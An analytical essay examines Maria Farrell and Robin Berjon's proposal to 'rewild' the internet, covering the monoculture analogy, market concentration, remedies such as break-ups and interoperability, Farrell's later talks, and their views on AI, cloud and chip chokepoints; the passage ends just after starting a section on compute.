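# Maria Farrell's program for rewilding the internet, and what it implies for AI

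## The 2024 essay that started the program

Rewilding the internet is a proposal to loosen a few large companies' hold on the technical systems the internet runs on. It takes its name and much of its reasoning from ecology, where rewilding means restoring the natural processes of a whole habitat instead of managing single species. Maria Farrell and Robin Berjon made the proposal in an April 2024 essay for the magazine Noema.

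Farrell is a writer and speaker who has spent more than twenty years in technology policy, at the World Bank, the International Chamber of Commerce and ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names. Berjon is a technologist who has helped write web standards and worked on data governance at The New York Times. RIPE Labs, a site for network engineers, reports that the essay has been translated into three languages.

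In *We Need To Rewild The Internet*, Farrell and Berjon argue that the internet has become a monoculture, a system dominated by one kind of supplier, technology or business model, so that one fault can harm all of it. They develop this claim through the example of German forestry, and they rely on it so heavily that what happened in those forests matters to their argument.

### The forest story

In the late 18th century, officials in Prussia and Saxony began replacing mixed woodland with straight rows of a single species. Farrell and Berjon take the story from the political anthropologist James C. Scott, who describes the record-keeping in more detail. In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott (1998) dates the new forestry to about 1765–1800, when treasury officials feared a shortage of wood and wanted a yield they could plan on. One forester, Johann Gottlieb Beckmann, sent assistants through a sample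 plot with boxes of nails in five colors, one for each size of tree. They put a nail of the matching color in every tree, then counted the trees by how many nails were missing from the boxes. Mathematicians then calculated the timber in a standard tree, and foresters drew up tables of yield by size and age.

At first the officials only measured the forest. Then they began to replant it to match the tables. They cleared the underbrush and planted trees of one species and one age in rows, which a crew with little training could tend by following written rules.

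This was profitable for one generation of trees. A rotation of conifers might take eighty years, and Scott argues that the first grew well largely because it drew on soil the old forest had built up. The second did badly because the tidy forest floor returned little to the soil, storms felled trees of the same age together, and pests that specialize in Norway spruce were surrounded by it.

Farrell and Berjon generalize from this that people who simplify a complex system destroy it, and may not notice until too late. They call the impulse the "pathology of command and control", a phrase from conservation biology. Holling and Meffe (1996), in *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management*, proposed a "Golden Rule" that managers should preserve the critical types and ranges of natural variation in a system, since its resilience depends on them. Cox (2016), in *The Pathology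 of Command and Control*, later combined this work with Scott's and others' into one formal theory, in which a central technical authority imposes fixes on a system through heavy control. The parable therefore has theory behind it, though that theory is about managing natural resources.

Some of the historical detail is shaky. The published summary of a later talk, Farrell's *We Need To Rewild The Internet*, moves the events to the 17th century and has lords cutting down the old forests for profit. Scott's dates support the essay, not the talk. The essay also says that the ruined plantations gave German the word *Waldsterben*, "forest death". Scott says much the same, but the word has a different history. Writers used it in 1922 of woods in Switzerland, and in 1930 of damage from mining and fumes in the Ruhr. By the time it became famous in the 1980s, it referred to forest death from air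 pollution. German History Intersections' *Forest Dieback, Spiegel Article Series* presents the 1981 magazine reports that tied it to acid rain. *Waldsterben 1.0 in den 1980er Jahren*, from the Bavarian conservation group BUND Naturschutz, says that the botanist Peter Schütt and the group's own Hubert Weiger coined the word on a press trip that same year, but the earlier uses rule this out.

None of this does the argument much harm, because a monoculture is equally fragile in any century, whatever Germans called the result. The size of the damage matters more. The essay says the forests ended up "all but dead", but an authority whom Scott quotes puts the loss at 20 to 30 percent of production over two or three generations of pure spruce. That is serious for a timber business, but it does not mean the forests were nearly dead. Scott also says he is using forestry as a metaphor, and foresters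 never fully achieved their plan, partly because people living nearby went on grazing animals and poaching firewood.

The spruce did well for eighty years, and Farrell and Berjon suggest that the internet's boom in the 2010s may have been the equivalent of the first harvest. If that is right, healthy profits and good service today don't count against their argument, because the spruce looked healthy at that stage too. But the forest comparison can't show whether the internet is in its first rotation or simply doing well. The argument needs evidence from networks to establish that.

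### A few owners, layer by layer

Engineers describe the internet as a stack of layers that make up a digital service, from cables or chips at the bottom to applications at the top. The original design kept key functions in separate layers that different operators could run, which left room for newcomers. Farrell and Berjon argue that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have spent a decade undoing this separation. The companies buy firms in neighboring layers, build private networks, and combine functions that different operators used to run into a single system they control. This creates chokepoints, places in the stack that much traffic or business must pass through, which gives the owner power and makes any failure spread.

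The essay concedes that the companies run more efficiently this way, but objects that they grew on an open network and are now closing it, so that no competitor will get the same start.

As of April 2024, Google and Apple had almost 85 percent of the world browser market, and their software ran more than 99 percent of mobile devices. Google handled 84 percent of searches. Amazon and Microsoft held over half of the cloud computing market. Google and Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects other firms' websites, answered around half of all domain name requests, the lookups that turn a site's name into a numerical address.

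Farrell and Berjon call these "near-planetary duopolies", which fits some of the markets better than others. An app developer has no alternative to the two companies with 99 percent of phones, but the two with half of the cloud market still have many rivals. The figures are more worrying when the layers are considered together, because Google appears in four of the five. A regulator who looked at each market separately could easily miss its combined power.

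Some engineers saw this coming. In 2019 Leslie Daigle, a former chair of the Internet Architecture Board, warned that consolidation was hardening network structures throughout the stack and breaking the principle that the internet has no "permanent favorites". Standards bodies responded with several initiatives, which achieved little. Farrell and Berjon blame the engineers' taste for technical minutiae and their inability to set aside their employers' interests. They also borrow an explanation from ecology, the "shifting baseline", in which each generation takes the nature it grew up with as normal. Similarly, someone who has only known two app stores and one search engine won't feel that anything is missing.

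### Redundancy without diversity

The essay's best evidence about networks is the story of a train fire, which Farrell and Berjon take from David Clark, an MIT professor who worked on some of the internet's earliest protocols. On July 18, 2001, eleven cars of a sixty-car freight train derailed in the Howard Street Tunnel in Baltimore. A punctured car leaked a chemical that caught fire. The brick walls trapped the heat, and the tunnel reached nearly 2,000 degrees Fahrenheit. A water main more than three feet wide burst overhead, and the fire took about five days to put out.

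WorldCom, then the second-largest long-distance telephone company in the United States, had fiber-optic cables in the tunnel. It had planned for accidents by spreading its traffic over several fiber networks, so that if one failed, the others would keep working. But because of the local terrain, all of those networks ran through the same tunnel. US internet traffic slowed almost at once, and WorldCom's East Coast and transatlantic phone lines went down. The company's networks were redundant but not diverse, because one event could destroy them all.

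Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of three networks has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. But if all three run through a tunnel that has a one in a thousand chance of a serious fire that year, the chance of losing all three is at least one in a thousand, about a thousand times higher. Adding a fourth network would barely reduce that risk unless it took a different route.

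The example supports a slightly different conclusion from the one the essay's argument depends on, though. Geography created the chokepoint in Baltimore, and it didn't take a monopolist. If a court had split WorldCom into three companies the year before, all three might well have leased fiber in that tunnel. A policy can increase competition between firms without diversifying the things they depend on.

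A case from 2016 is closer to the essay's target. On October 21, attackers took over tens of thousands of household devices, such as security webcams and baby monitors, and used them to flood Dyn, a company that answered domain name requests for other businesses. Amazon, PayPal, CNN, The New York Times and dozens of other major sites became unreachable. The shared dependency was a company that each customer had chosen separately. Fastly's share price surged after an outage at the cloud provider took prominent websites offline in 2021, apparently because news coverage showed investors how many businesses depended on it.

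### The reserve that was too small

Farrell and Berjon see diversity as the cure, but they don't think it is enough to plant alternatives wherever there is room. Their caution comes from the Oostvaardersplassen, a Dutch nature reserve on about 20 square miles of reclaimed land near Amsterdam. In the 1980s the government ecologist Frans Vera argued that reeds and scrub would take over the reserve unless large animals grazed there. The wild cattle and ponies that once grazed there were extinct, so the state forest agency brought in Heck cattle and a semi-feral Polish breed of pony as stand-ins.

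The reserve had no predators, and a plan for a corridor to another reserve was never carried out. The herds grew until the winter vegetation could not feed them. The public watched cattle and ponies starve, and from 2018 the authorities intervened with welfare checks and culling. Farrell and Berjon compare the reserve with Yellowstone, whose 3,472 square miles are probably enough to absorb a change like the return of wolves. They conclude that the Dutch site was too small and too isolated, and call the outcome "an embarrassing but necessary lesson".

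Farrell and Berjon don't say what the internet's Oostvaardersplassen would be, but they write hopefully about newsletters, blogs, Bluesky and the Fediverse, a family of social networks whose independently run servers exchange posts. By their own reasoning, such projects should struggle while they are small and users can't easily move between them and the big platforms, so the projects need to connect to the dominant services to succeed. The essay isn't wholly consistent on this. An archived copy of Noema's *We Need To Rewild The Internet* (2024) closes by praising the "pocket forest", a dense patch of trees in a city, as the surest way to regenerate urban vegetation. Pocket forests are tiny, usually isolated and deliberately planted.

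### The remedies

Farrell and Berjon have no wish to go back to the internet of the 1990s, with every organization running its own mail server. They would test each change against the values of the original design, for instance by asking whether a new standard keeps the network open to many uses or tunes it to suit the biggest firms. Their main proposals are these:

- Break-ups: the law would impose structural separation, which forbids one company to own two layers or lines of business, on services such as search and social media, as the US government once broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T.
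- Mandatory interoperability, the ability of rival services to work together: users could then switch without losing contacts or data, so a dominant service would have to keep them by being good.
- A levy on search engines: governments would collect it to pay openly for browsers and other shared infrastructure.
- Legally backed standards: a legislature creates a right, and technical experts write the signal that lets software exercise it automatically.
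- Cooperative bodies such as internet exchange points: network operators meet there, often as a non-profit association, and agree to carry each other's data at little or no cost.

The essay also proposes public money for research and government procurement that favors competition, and it calls on universities to refuse funding from technology firms.

The proposals depend on one another. Farrell and Berjon cite the writer Cory Doctorow, who expects break-ups to take decades and wants interoperability first, because it would reduce the money that the largest firms spend on keeping rivals out. The levy addresses a problem that antitrust enforcement would create. Browsers are free to users because search companies, mainly Google, pay to be the default search engine. Stopping those payments would help rival search engines but also take away the main income of a browser like Firefox.

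The model for legally backed standards is Global Privacy Control, which Berjon helped to develop. A 2018 California law gave people the right to refuse the sale of their personal data through an automatic signal and left experts to define it. In July 2021 the state's attorney general required businesses to honor the signal from Californian visitors. This division of labor makes sense because engineers alone can't compel anyone and legislators are poor at writing protocols. But when the essay appeared, neither Chrome nor Safari supported the signal. The companies that make them had 85 percent of the browser market, so the concentration that the remedy is meant to reduce was limiting its reach.

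Exchange points have the best record, because they already exist and work. Farrell and Berjon connect them to the economist Elinor Ostrom, who found people managing shared resources such as fisheries without waiting for an outside authority. Her finding applied to people who were well informed about the problem and one another, and who could build trust. A few hundred network operators can meet those conditions, but it is harder to see how a search engine's users would.

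The essay praises the antitrust enforcers then in office in Washington, who had begun to look for chokepoints in AI too. But it considers them too timid about infrastructure and existing dominance. It argues that rewilding something already built means "razing to the ground the structures that block out light".

That line is awkward for an argument that starts from the dangers of command and control. Holling and Meffe wrote that the cure could not come from more regulation, and put their hopes in incentives, flexible agencies, self-reliant industries and knowledgeable citizens. They may have been too sweeping. The response to the *Waldsterben* of the 1980s included an ordinary regulation, a 1983 rule on large furnaces, which BUND Naturschutz credits with cutting the sulfur that reached the forests by 80 to 90 percent. Break-ups also fit the ecological argument fairly well, since a court that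 splits a company removes a controller and need not decide what replaces it. Interoperability and the levy are harder to reconcile with it. Some authority has to specify the connections and police firms that, as Farrell and Berjon say of the European experience, are determined to get around them. Another has to choose which browsers get the money. Farrell and Berjon want that choice under "open, transnational, multistakeholder oversight" but do not say who would sit on the board.

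## How Farrell developed the idea in talks, interviews and a book

After the essay came out, Farrell and Berjon divided the work. In Privacy International's summer 2025 podcast *Rewilding the Internet with Maria Farrell*, Farrell said that she does the writing and Berjon does "the actual building".

Farrell developed her half of the idea in talks. In late 2024 she gave two keynotes in Australia for Web Directions, which runs conferences for people who build websites. One was on November 28 (Conffab, *Dev Summit 24 Keynote afternoon day 2*, 2024). On May 12, 2025 she spoke in the opening session of RIPE 90 in Lisbon, a meeting of the engineers who run networks in Europe and beyond. That year she also spoke at PublicSpaces in Amsterdam and at Norad, the Norwegian development agency, in Oslo. On July 1, RIPE (2025) announced a podcast with her. In May 2026 she and Berjon attended a University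 of Edinburgh workshop inspired by their essay.

According to a conference biography, Farrell's book is titled *Rewild the Internet: This is How We Resist Big Tech* and is due out in the US and UK in late 2026. It doesn't seem to have come out by early December. Farrell told Privacy International that the book would go through the internet layer by layer, with a chapter on the internet in wartime, and that she wanted to write something "a bit odd, a bit strange" instead of another diagnosis. For now, her talks and interviews are the best guide to what she has added to the idea since 2024.

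The biggest change is that Farrell worries about democracy in the talks, while her concerns in the essay were mostly about competition and reliability.

### Platforms and autocrats

In *Rewilding the Internet*, one of the Australian keynotes, Farrell showed a slide of three phone-shaped boxes full of scattered dots. The boxes stood for Meta, Google and TikTok, and the dots were users, none of them touching. On these platforms, she argued, a person's only real connection is to the algorithm that decides what they see. The companies keep friends' posts out of people's feeds, let disinformation in, bury links to outside news sites and make it hard to leave. Autocrats treat citizens the same way. They crush the press and weaken families, unions and civic groups, which are rival sources of information and help.

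She connects this to ownership through her "OFG theory" of internet governance, short for "one fucking guy". One man at each company decides what the algorithm shows, and in her view several of these men now share the autocrats' politics. Both keynotes came soon after Donald Trump's re-election. In Lisbon she said that the photograph of technology executives in the front row at his inauguration had changed a great many minds in European policy circles.

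Her evidence comes mainly from experience. She says that someone with 40,000 or 50,000 followers may usually get 500 to 700 likes, but adding a link to a newspaper will make them feel as if they have 22 followers. She also says Instagram congratulated the journalist Marie Le Conte because more than half of her friends and family had engaged with a post. Both anecdotes are about social media. A firm that lays cables or rents out servers doesn't come between friends in this way, so Farrell still needs the essay's argument about chokepoints to cover the lower layers of the stack.

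Platforms also differ from dictatorships in that anyone can delete Instagram without fear of the police. Farrell answers that leaving is too hard, and compares the platforms to an abusive partner who takes the car keys. Someone who quits Facebook loses touch with the people who stay, whereas a Proton Mail user can email Gmail users. The comparison with autocracy is therefore most useful as an argument for making it easy to leave.

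In *Let's rewild the internet*, Farrell (2025) asked the engineers in Lisbon five questions that the British Labour politician Tony Benn used to ask powerful people. He asked what power they had, where they got it, whose interests they used it in and who they were accountable to. The last question was "How do we get rid of you?" Benn believed that people who can't answer it don't live in a democracy.

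Mark Zuckerberg could give some answer to Benn's first four questions. But he controls most of the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders can't remove him, and users can only leave one at a time. Nobody can vote out the owner of a bakery either, but that matters little because there are other bakeries and a bakery doesn't decide what its customers read. For a company, the answer to Benn's last question depends on whether users can go elsewhere and whether a government can and will break the company up.

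### Homes, mosaics and hedgerows

Farrell dislikes hearing technology companies call their products an "ecosystem". She calls them plantations, where the only relationship is predation. In a real ecosystem, species also help or tolerate one another, and everything eventually dies, so "nobody gets to be king forever". Elena Rovenskaya, a mathematician who models such systems, was more sympathetic to the term at the Edinburgh workshop. According to the notes of Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Rewilding the Web*, she described digital platforms as places where firms both cooperate and compete, for instance by sharing data while guarding their intellectual property. She thinks this mixture makes the platforms hard to dislodge. If she is right, they are hard to dislodge partly because they have the variety of relationships that Farrell says they lack.

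Farrell prefers to call the internet a "habitat", because a habitat is a home. She argues that people will do more to defend their home than to improve a company's product, and she sees it as a writer's job to supply language that political movements can use. She adds that "clumpy networks" make good habitats. Real friendships form such a network, with clusters of people who know one another well and looser links between the clusters. Sociologists have found that jobs and homes often come through the looser links, and so do political alliances. Farrell's example is the group of lesbian and gay Londoners who joined striking miners on their protests in the mid-1980s and later received the miners' support. But clumpiness alone doesn't protect a network. Facebook began as a map of real friendships, and the company added the algorithmic feed on top.

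Farrell told the engineers in Lisbon that they were the internet's version of the fungal networks that connect trees underground, because the internet depends on their knowledge and trust in one another. These networks carry sugar, water and chemical warnings between trees. The Prussian foresters didn't know about them and destroyed them along with the old forest. Ecologists dispute how much trees exchange this way, and Farrell's claim that the networks span continents is hard to believe. Her point about engineers still holds, because internet exchange points do run partly on personal trust.

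Her most useful new idea is the mosaic habitat, a patchwork of small habitats with corridors between them. A wild bee can't live on a huge field of rapeseed, because it flowers for only two months a year. The bee does better where bog, woodland and meadow lie side by side, linked by hedgerows and streams. On the internet, the patches would be services with different business models and degrees of privacy, and the corridors would be connections that let people and data move between them.

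Farrell now says that a small habitat can work if it connects to others, which clears up the essay's inconsistency about the Dutch reserve and the pocket forests. She asked the engineers to stop rejecting good ideas just because they "will never scale", since diversity and resilience matter too. She conceded that a small patch can't support a wolf or a mountain lion. Some internet services may also be unable to work at a small scale. A search engine needs an index of much of the web, and DuckDuckGo, which Farrell recommends, relies on Microsoft's.

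Farrell makes an exception to her call for diversity for the internet's names and numbers. When an engineer asked about ICANN, her former employer, she replied that the internet plainly needs a single authoritative system for them, and that the only question is who governs it. A rewilded internet would therefore keep at least one chokepoint, and its users would have to put Benn's questions to whoever ran it.

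Farrell told Privacy International that she was surprised to learn there is "no balance of nature". An ecosystem may settle for a while, but then a hard winter or an invasive species changes it again. For the internet, this means that a government's work wouldn't be finished once it had broken up a few companies.

It fits less well with another of her lines, that rewilders "get out of the way" and let things grow. She illustrates this with two photographs of a Scottish valley, bare in one and wooded in the other after the owners removed the sheep and deer. But rewilders disagree about how much to intervene, as she admits. Eoghan Daltun, who restored a rainforest near her home in southwest Ireland, recommends little more than a fence to keep out deer and sheep. Others want to plant trees, and some biologists point out that woodland seeds itself only where trees already grow nearby.

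The organizers of the Edinburgh workshop raised the same problem, asking how monopolies could have arisen on a decentralized internet if decentralization were enough to prevent them. Georgie Newson, a doctoral student there, argued that anyone can use the slogan "letting nature be" for their own ends, because people can call almost any arrangement natural. She preferred the word "rewilding" to "self-organization" because it implies continuing regulation to support diversity. Her reading suits Farrell's politics better than "get out of the way" does, since Farrell blames deregulation for the monopolies.

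### Knocking down skyscrapers and paying for Signal

Her strategy has two parts. In the first, governments "knock down those skyscrapers", her image for companies that have spread across the layers of the stack. They would use two tools the essay had already proposed, structural separation and mandatory interoperability. She says American competition authorities were asleep for twenty years, partly because they assumed a monopoly does no harm if it charges users nothing. She reminds audiences that the United States invented antitrust law when the industrial magnates of the late 19th century had grown strong enough to threaten the government.

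The second part is for everyone else. After a slide urging Australians to give their politicians hell, she showed one headed "If that doesn't work (fast)", with a list of services to use instead:

- DuckDuckGo for search, and Firefox (which she lists under its maker's name, Mozilla) or Brave as a browser
- Proton for email and shared documents, and Signal for messages
- Bluesky or Mastodon for social media
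- Buttondown or Ghost for newsletters, along with a blog on one's own domain

Farrell asks people to pay for things like Signal, to which she gives five or ten dollars a month. In the other keynote, she also asked web developers to help write open standards and maintain open-source software.

Some of these alternatives are less independent than they look. Besides DuckDuckGo's reliance on Microsoft, Brave runs on browser code whose development Google leads, and Firefox depends on Google's payments for search. Someone who adopted the whole list would avoid a lot of tracking but still rely on some of the same suppliers, much as WorldCom's separate networks all ran through one tunnel in Baltimore.

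Farrell accepts that consumer choices won't be enough. She told Privacy International that nobody will solve the climate crisis by giving up plastic straws, and that the internet's problems are "also structural". She defends the list because she sees freedoms as "additive": people who leave one platform regain some skill and confidence, and join a larger group that can demand more. Competition from small services can also change the big ones. She says managers at Threads, Meta's rival to Twitter, had called some things impossible but began offering them after Bluesky did.

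That is a good argument for doing both parts at once. The heading on her slide suggests that the second part is a backup, which the argument supports poorly, because if governments fail to act, individual choices would have to make the structural changes that she says they can't make.

The talk after Farrell's at RIPE 90 happened to provide a test case. The speaker, Timo Hilbrink, had worked for 25 years at XS4ALL, a Dutch internet provider that hackers founded in 1993 and sold to the telecom company KPN in 1998. In 2019 KPN announced that it would retire the brand. A customer petition gathered 55,000 signatures within four weeks, but a court case and an attempt to buy the company both failed. The campaigners then borrowed €2.5 million from more than 3,000 people in four days, and that November they launched a new provider, Freedom Internet.

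Freedom Internet has a better answer than most companies to Benn's last question. A non-profit foundation can veto changes to its core principles, and a digital rights group, Bits of Freedom, owns its main domain name and can take it back. But the company reaches homes over other firms' fiber, which it can use because the Dutch regulator makes network owners share their lines. The consumers' alternative therefore depended on the state acting first. Staying independent was hard even in small matters. Hilbrink said it was almost impossible to find a platform for trading the company's shares that didn't run on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud.

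It is also expensive. In the archived live chat from RIPE 90 (2025), Shane Kerr, an attendee, wrote that Freedom Internet would cost him about €30 a month more than his current provider and that he couldn't justify €360 a year. Another participant replied that people say they want all sorts of things, but they almost always choose on price. If someone who hears the pitch at a conference of network engineers won't pay, most households won't either.

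Mozilla (2026) gave its October festival in Barcelona the theme "Wilding", inspired by ecological rewilding. Burns (2026), in *Rewilding the Web, Maria’s Version*, accuses Mozilla of stealing Farrell and Berjon's idea, and reproduces a post in which Berjon complains about the prospect of several weeks' work at $20 an hour. Burns is a friend of both, and nobody owns a metaphor taken from ecology. But if Mozilla did offer that rate, it was a bad offer from an organization that wants people to build alternatives.

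### Hope as a practice

Farrell calls hope a muscle that people strengthen by using it, preferably together. She thinks it often begins when someone with an idea discovers that others are already trying it. After one talk, members of a sex workers' collective in Sydney told her about the social network they were building, which had to be private enough to share warnings about dangerous clients and open enough to do business.

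Farrell contrasts this with cynicism, which she thinks is politically useful to the powerful. In her view, people who announce that privacy is dead are telling everyone else to stop thinking about it. She is also tired of opposing things. She says civil society groups have spent years begging companies and governments not to do harm, and should spend more of their time building what they want. In wartime, hope can take a form as practical as laying extra cable. She wants engineers in safer countries to learn from and help those who keep networks running in places such as Beirut and Gaza.

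The engineers in Lisbon found this inspiring and then began to list obstacles. In *How to not get overwhelmed*, a talk at RIPE 90 later that week, Anna Wilson said that everyone had been discussing Farrell's speech, but that she kept hearing reasons why nothing could be done, such as one company being too big or everybody's family using a certain app. During the speech, people in the live chat had joked about neighbors who prefer green-painted concrete to plants. When someone later listed innovation without permission among the internet's founding principles, Kerr agreed that nobody needs permission, "Just a credit card to open your AWS account".

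Wilson replied to the pessimists with Clayton Christensen's theory of disruption. Minicomputer makers had no use for the first 5¼-inch hard drives, which held less than the 8-inch drives they already bought. Small firms put the new drives into personal computers, which looked like toys but improved until they were good enough for the minicomputer makers' customers, who switched. Wilson concluded that big, profitable companies become incapable of doing certain things, and that engineers can work on one layer without repairing all the others.

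The story is encouraging, but it leaves out that Microsoft came to dominate personal computer operating systems. Disruption can replace one dominant company with another, and today's giants can also buy promising rivals while they are still small. Wilson's advice needs to be combined with the first half of Farrell's strategy.

### Wildness, security and the state

When Farrell and Berjon first tried out the idea, some people told them that nobody wants a wilder internet. Policymakers had complained about the online "Wild West" for twenty years. Farrell replies that a rewilded internet would feel calmer. She compares today's internet to a battery farm, where hens peck one another to death, which they don't do when they can scratch around in a garden. Similarly, she blames a business model that rewards whatever holds attention for the misogyny that reaches teenage boys and the false vaccine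 rumors that left relatives of hers in tears at the doctor's office.

This is plausible for material that an algorithm pushes at people who didn't ask for it, but less so for harassment or fraud, which also happen by email and in small forums with no such algorithm. Even with kinder owners, a small service may lack the staff to deal with a determined stalker.

At RIPE 90, another engineer asked how wildness could coexist with new rules such as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products. Farrell recalled ferry sinkings and disco fires from her youth in the 1980s, which she blamed on missing safety laws, and said she mainly wanted officials to enforce existing competition laws. She admitted this didn't really answer his question. Dmytro Kohmanyuk asked whether the "EuroStack", a proposed set of European alternatives to American technology, would include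 Russia. She talked about the danger of relying on foreign companies for public services, and when he pressed her, she moved on. Earlier in the talk, though, she had warned against replacing American giants with European ones.

The hardest objections came from Farrell's friend Gus Hosein, who runs Privacy International. He told her that he found both interoperability and state-built infrastructure "mildly terrifying", and he much preferred the mosaics. He likes keeping his Signal conversations apart from his WhatsApp ones, and he fears that connecting services would weaken their security. On state-built infrastructure, he pointed to the telephone system, which governments helped to shape and which had surveillance built in.

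Farrell took the security point seriously. Years earlier she had belonged to a working group on interoperability, where staff from Google or Facebook asked how someone who had suffered stalking could take their block list to a new service. She called this possible but very tricky, and said lives depend on getting it right. It is tricky because the stalker may use another name on the new service, and the list itself reveals whom the victim fears. Mosaics still have this problem because they need corridors, and in nature corridors can carry diseases and invasive species as well as bees.

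She gave no direct reply about surveillance. She opposes ID cards and back doors in encryption, so she hardly trusts governments with private messages. Yet the first half of her strategy relies on what she calls "the coercive power of the state". A court can order a company to sell its browser without learning anything about people's conversations. Compulsory interoperability is riskier, because officials would have to approve how private messages pass between services, and a government that wanted to read them could make access a condition of approval.

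## What Farrell and Berjon say about AI, cloud computing and chips

Farrell and Berjon have said much less about AI than about the internet. In their 2024 essay, they put AI companies near the end of a long list of infrastructure to diversify, after browsers, cloud providers and app stores. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, the antitrust officials they praise, were looking for AI chokepoints in chips, datasets, computing capacity, algorithms, distribution platforms and user interfaces. Farrell and Berjon called this "potentially good news" because it might stop today's giants from extending their dominance to AI. Khan and Kanter left when the administration changed, and Farrell and Berjon proposed nothing specific to AI themselves.

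### Chatbots and the open web

Neither of Farrell's Australian keynotes discusses AI. She discussed it most fully in August 2025 on the Privacy International podcast, when Gus Hosein asked whether it was too late to rewild the web. He said Google used to send people to websites and now gives them an AI summary. Farrell replied that she didn't know what would become of the web, which had let many people reach many others. But she did know that the companies would prefer each person to deal directly with them, through a chatbot that draws on what other people wrote.

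This goes further than the isolation she sees in social media. A post that Instagram picks for a user may still come from somebody the user has heard of, but a chatbot can answer a question without the user learning that people wrote the material behind the answer.

Farrell worries most that fewer people can earn a living by writing or making art, because AI companies automatically copy work from the web and sell answers that compete with it. Knowing that companies would copy her own work had put her off publishing, and she had just sent out her first newsletter in a year. Other people are retreating to Discord servers and Telegram groups, which she compared to microclimates. These groups are a bit like the patches in her mosaic habitat, but the corridors between them are missing, because strangers can't find a private group through a search engine.

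Scraping is awkward for Farrell to oppose, because her essay with Berjon praises it. They took from Cory Doctorow the idea of "competitive compatibility", in which newcomers use bots, scraping and reverse engineering to connect to a dominant service without permission. AI companies now scrape novelists' work and small websites. In this case the scraper is the more powerful party, but a law against all scraping would restrict a small search engine as well as OpenAI. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* treats data as one of AI's chokepoints and recommends nondiscriminatory access to it, which would help new AI companies compete with established ones but would not help novelists.

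Farrell also said that the companies don't care whether AI does a job badly, so long as they can fire the people who used to do it. Her point about quality is now dated. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported that Anthropic's model did at least as well as a human professional on 41.3 percent of a set of real freelance projects, compared with 2.5 percent for the best system a year earlier. Better AI makes her main worry more serious, because people who get a good answer from a chatbot have less reason to visit the site the answer came from.

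Farrell's most concrete suggestion concerned Nvidia, which designs most of the specialized chips for training and running AI. Its chief executive had argued that Nvidia should be free to sell to China because its products are basic infrastructure. Farrell answered that societies usually regulate infrastructure heavily, as a utility, and nationalize it when they have to.

She didn't say what this would involve. Utility rules typically cap prices and oblige a company to serve every customer on the same terms, so Nvidia might have to offer a small Dutch cloud company the same terms as Microsoft when chips were scarce. That would make Nvidia more accountable, but it wouldn't diversify the chip market, since regulated utilities such as water companies are usually still the only supplier in their area.

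### Berjon's test for infrastructure

Berjon approaches AI through a general theory of infrastructure. *The Infrastructure Shock* starts with a city water treatment plant, where someone checks bacterial plates for pathogens every day of the year. Infrastructure needs constant attention, he argues, because people share it and use it for purposes nobody can predict. Older systems spread slowly enough for institutions to develop around them. Search, app stores, maps and social media became essential too quickly for that, so the companies that owned them took on the role of those institutions. Berjon now regards those companies as governing bodies that "happen to also own some computers".

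He distinguishes a system that people share from a thing that many people each own, such as a microwave oven. He doesn't apply this to AI, but AI models can be either. ChatGPT is a shared system, because everyone's questions go to machines OpenAI controls, and OpenAI can change the model for all users overnight. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run, is more like the microwave oven.

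Berjon's *Digital Sovereignty* defines the term as "the exercise of authority or power over the digital sphere". A society is sovereign in this sense if it can decide who runs the digital infrastructure it depends on, and how. Berjon thinks sovereignty depends mostly on structural power, because whoever operates a system writes its rules into the code, in more detail than a regulator can match. Keeping data inside a country achieves little if a foreign company still decides what happens to it. He is scathing about American firms that build data centers in return for land, water and electricity, and let the host government call the result "sovereign".

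To find out where structural power lies, Berjon counts a component as infrastructure only if it is hard to replace, people put it to many different uses, and they suffer if they lose access. If it were easy to replace, competition would limit the owner's power. If it had only one use, its users could organize against the owner more easily, and if nobody suffered without it, control of it wouldn't matter much.

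Berjon's examples include search, browsers, payments and cloud services, but not AI models. He accepts that AI raises real strategic concerns, though fewer than the hype suggests. He complains that think tanks neglect everything else, and argues that even the best AI "will achieve nothing in a world of captured infrastructure".

Berjon's own projects have mostly been in social media. Farrell describes one of them, Free Our Feeds, as a campaign for "algorithmic plurality", which would let people choose who ranks the posts they see. Berjon admires the AT Protocol, the open system behind Bluesky, because it splits a social network into parts that separate organizations can run. That way, nobody has to build a whole rival to Facebook. Eurosky, a project he recommends, aims to run such parts in Europe.

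In *When, How, and Why to Abandon the Internet*, Hendrix and Rand (2026) collected voice memos from Berjon and others for a Tech Policy Press podcast, partly because AI agents might overrun the internet and leave little room for people. The writer Douglas Rushkoff advised leaving the internet to the banks and practicing democracy offline. Free Our Feeds and Eurosky rest on the more hopeful assumption that people can take over the online world one component at a time.

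### Cloud scares and an Airbus for AI

Berjon has been more specific about the cloud, on which most AI runs. In a November 2025 column for Project Syndicate, which the Indian newspaper DT Next republished as *Digital sovereignty*, he wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft control over 60 percent of the global cloud market. The previous month, an outage at Amazon Web Services disrupted thousands of services, from banking platforms to home security cameras, and Microsoft's cloud failed a few days later.

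Those were accidents, but Berjon fears an American president could do the same on purpose. After Donald Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, Microsoft cancelled Khan's email account. Microsoft has denied suspending its services to the court as a whole. Even the loss of one official's account is worrying for any public body that keeps its files with an American company.

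Berjon argues that European firms can already run good cloud services, and that the three American providers won because they earned enough elsewhere in the stack to subsidize their move into the cloud. He proposes a "break-and-build" strategy. The EU would break up monopolies by enforcing its Digital Markets Act, a law on dominant platforms, with more staff and open standard-setting instead of private talks with each company. It would build sector by sector, perhaps starting with the cloud services that governments buy.

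He also says that an "Airbus for AI" is worth considering. Middle powers would jointly create a public AI company, much as Airbus was created in 1970. Airbus succeeded, but that left two dominant makers of large airliners, the kind of duopoly that the 2024 essay criticizes. For a country with no AI supplier of its own, a third or fourth giant that answers to its government might still be a big improvement.

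Berjon himself doubts that publicly funded champions, such as a European search engine, can usually work, because other companies control how products reach users. He wants every project to explain how people will come to adopt it. A publicly funded AI company would need to get onto phones that run Apple's or Google's software, and it would probably also have to buy its chips from Nvidia.

### Where AI is a monoculture

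Berjon's three questions have different answers at different layers of AI. Compute, the computing capacity companies use to train and run models, is the layer closest to a monoculture.

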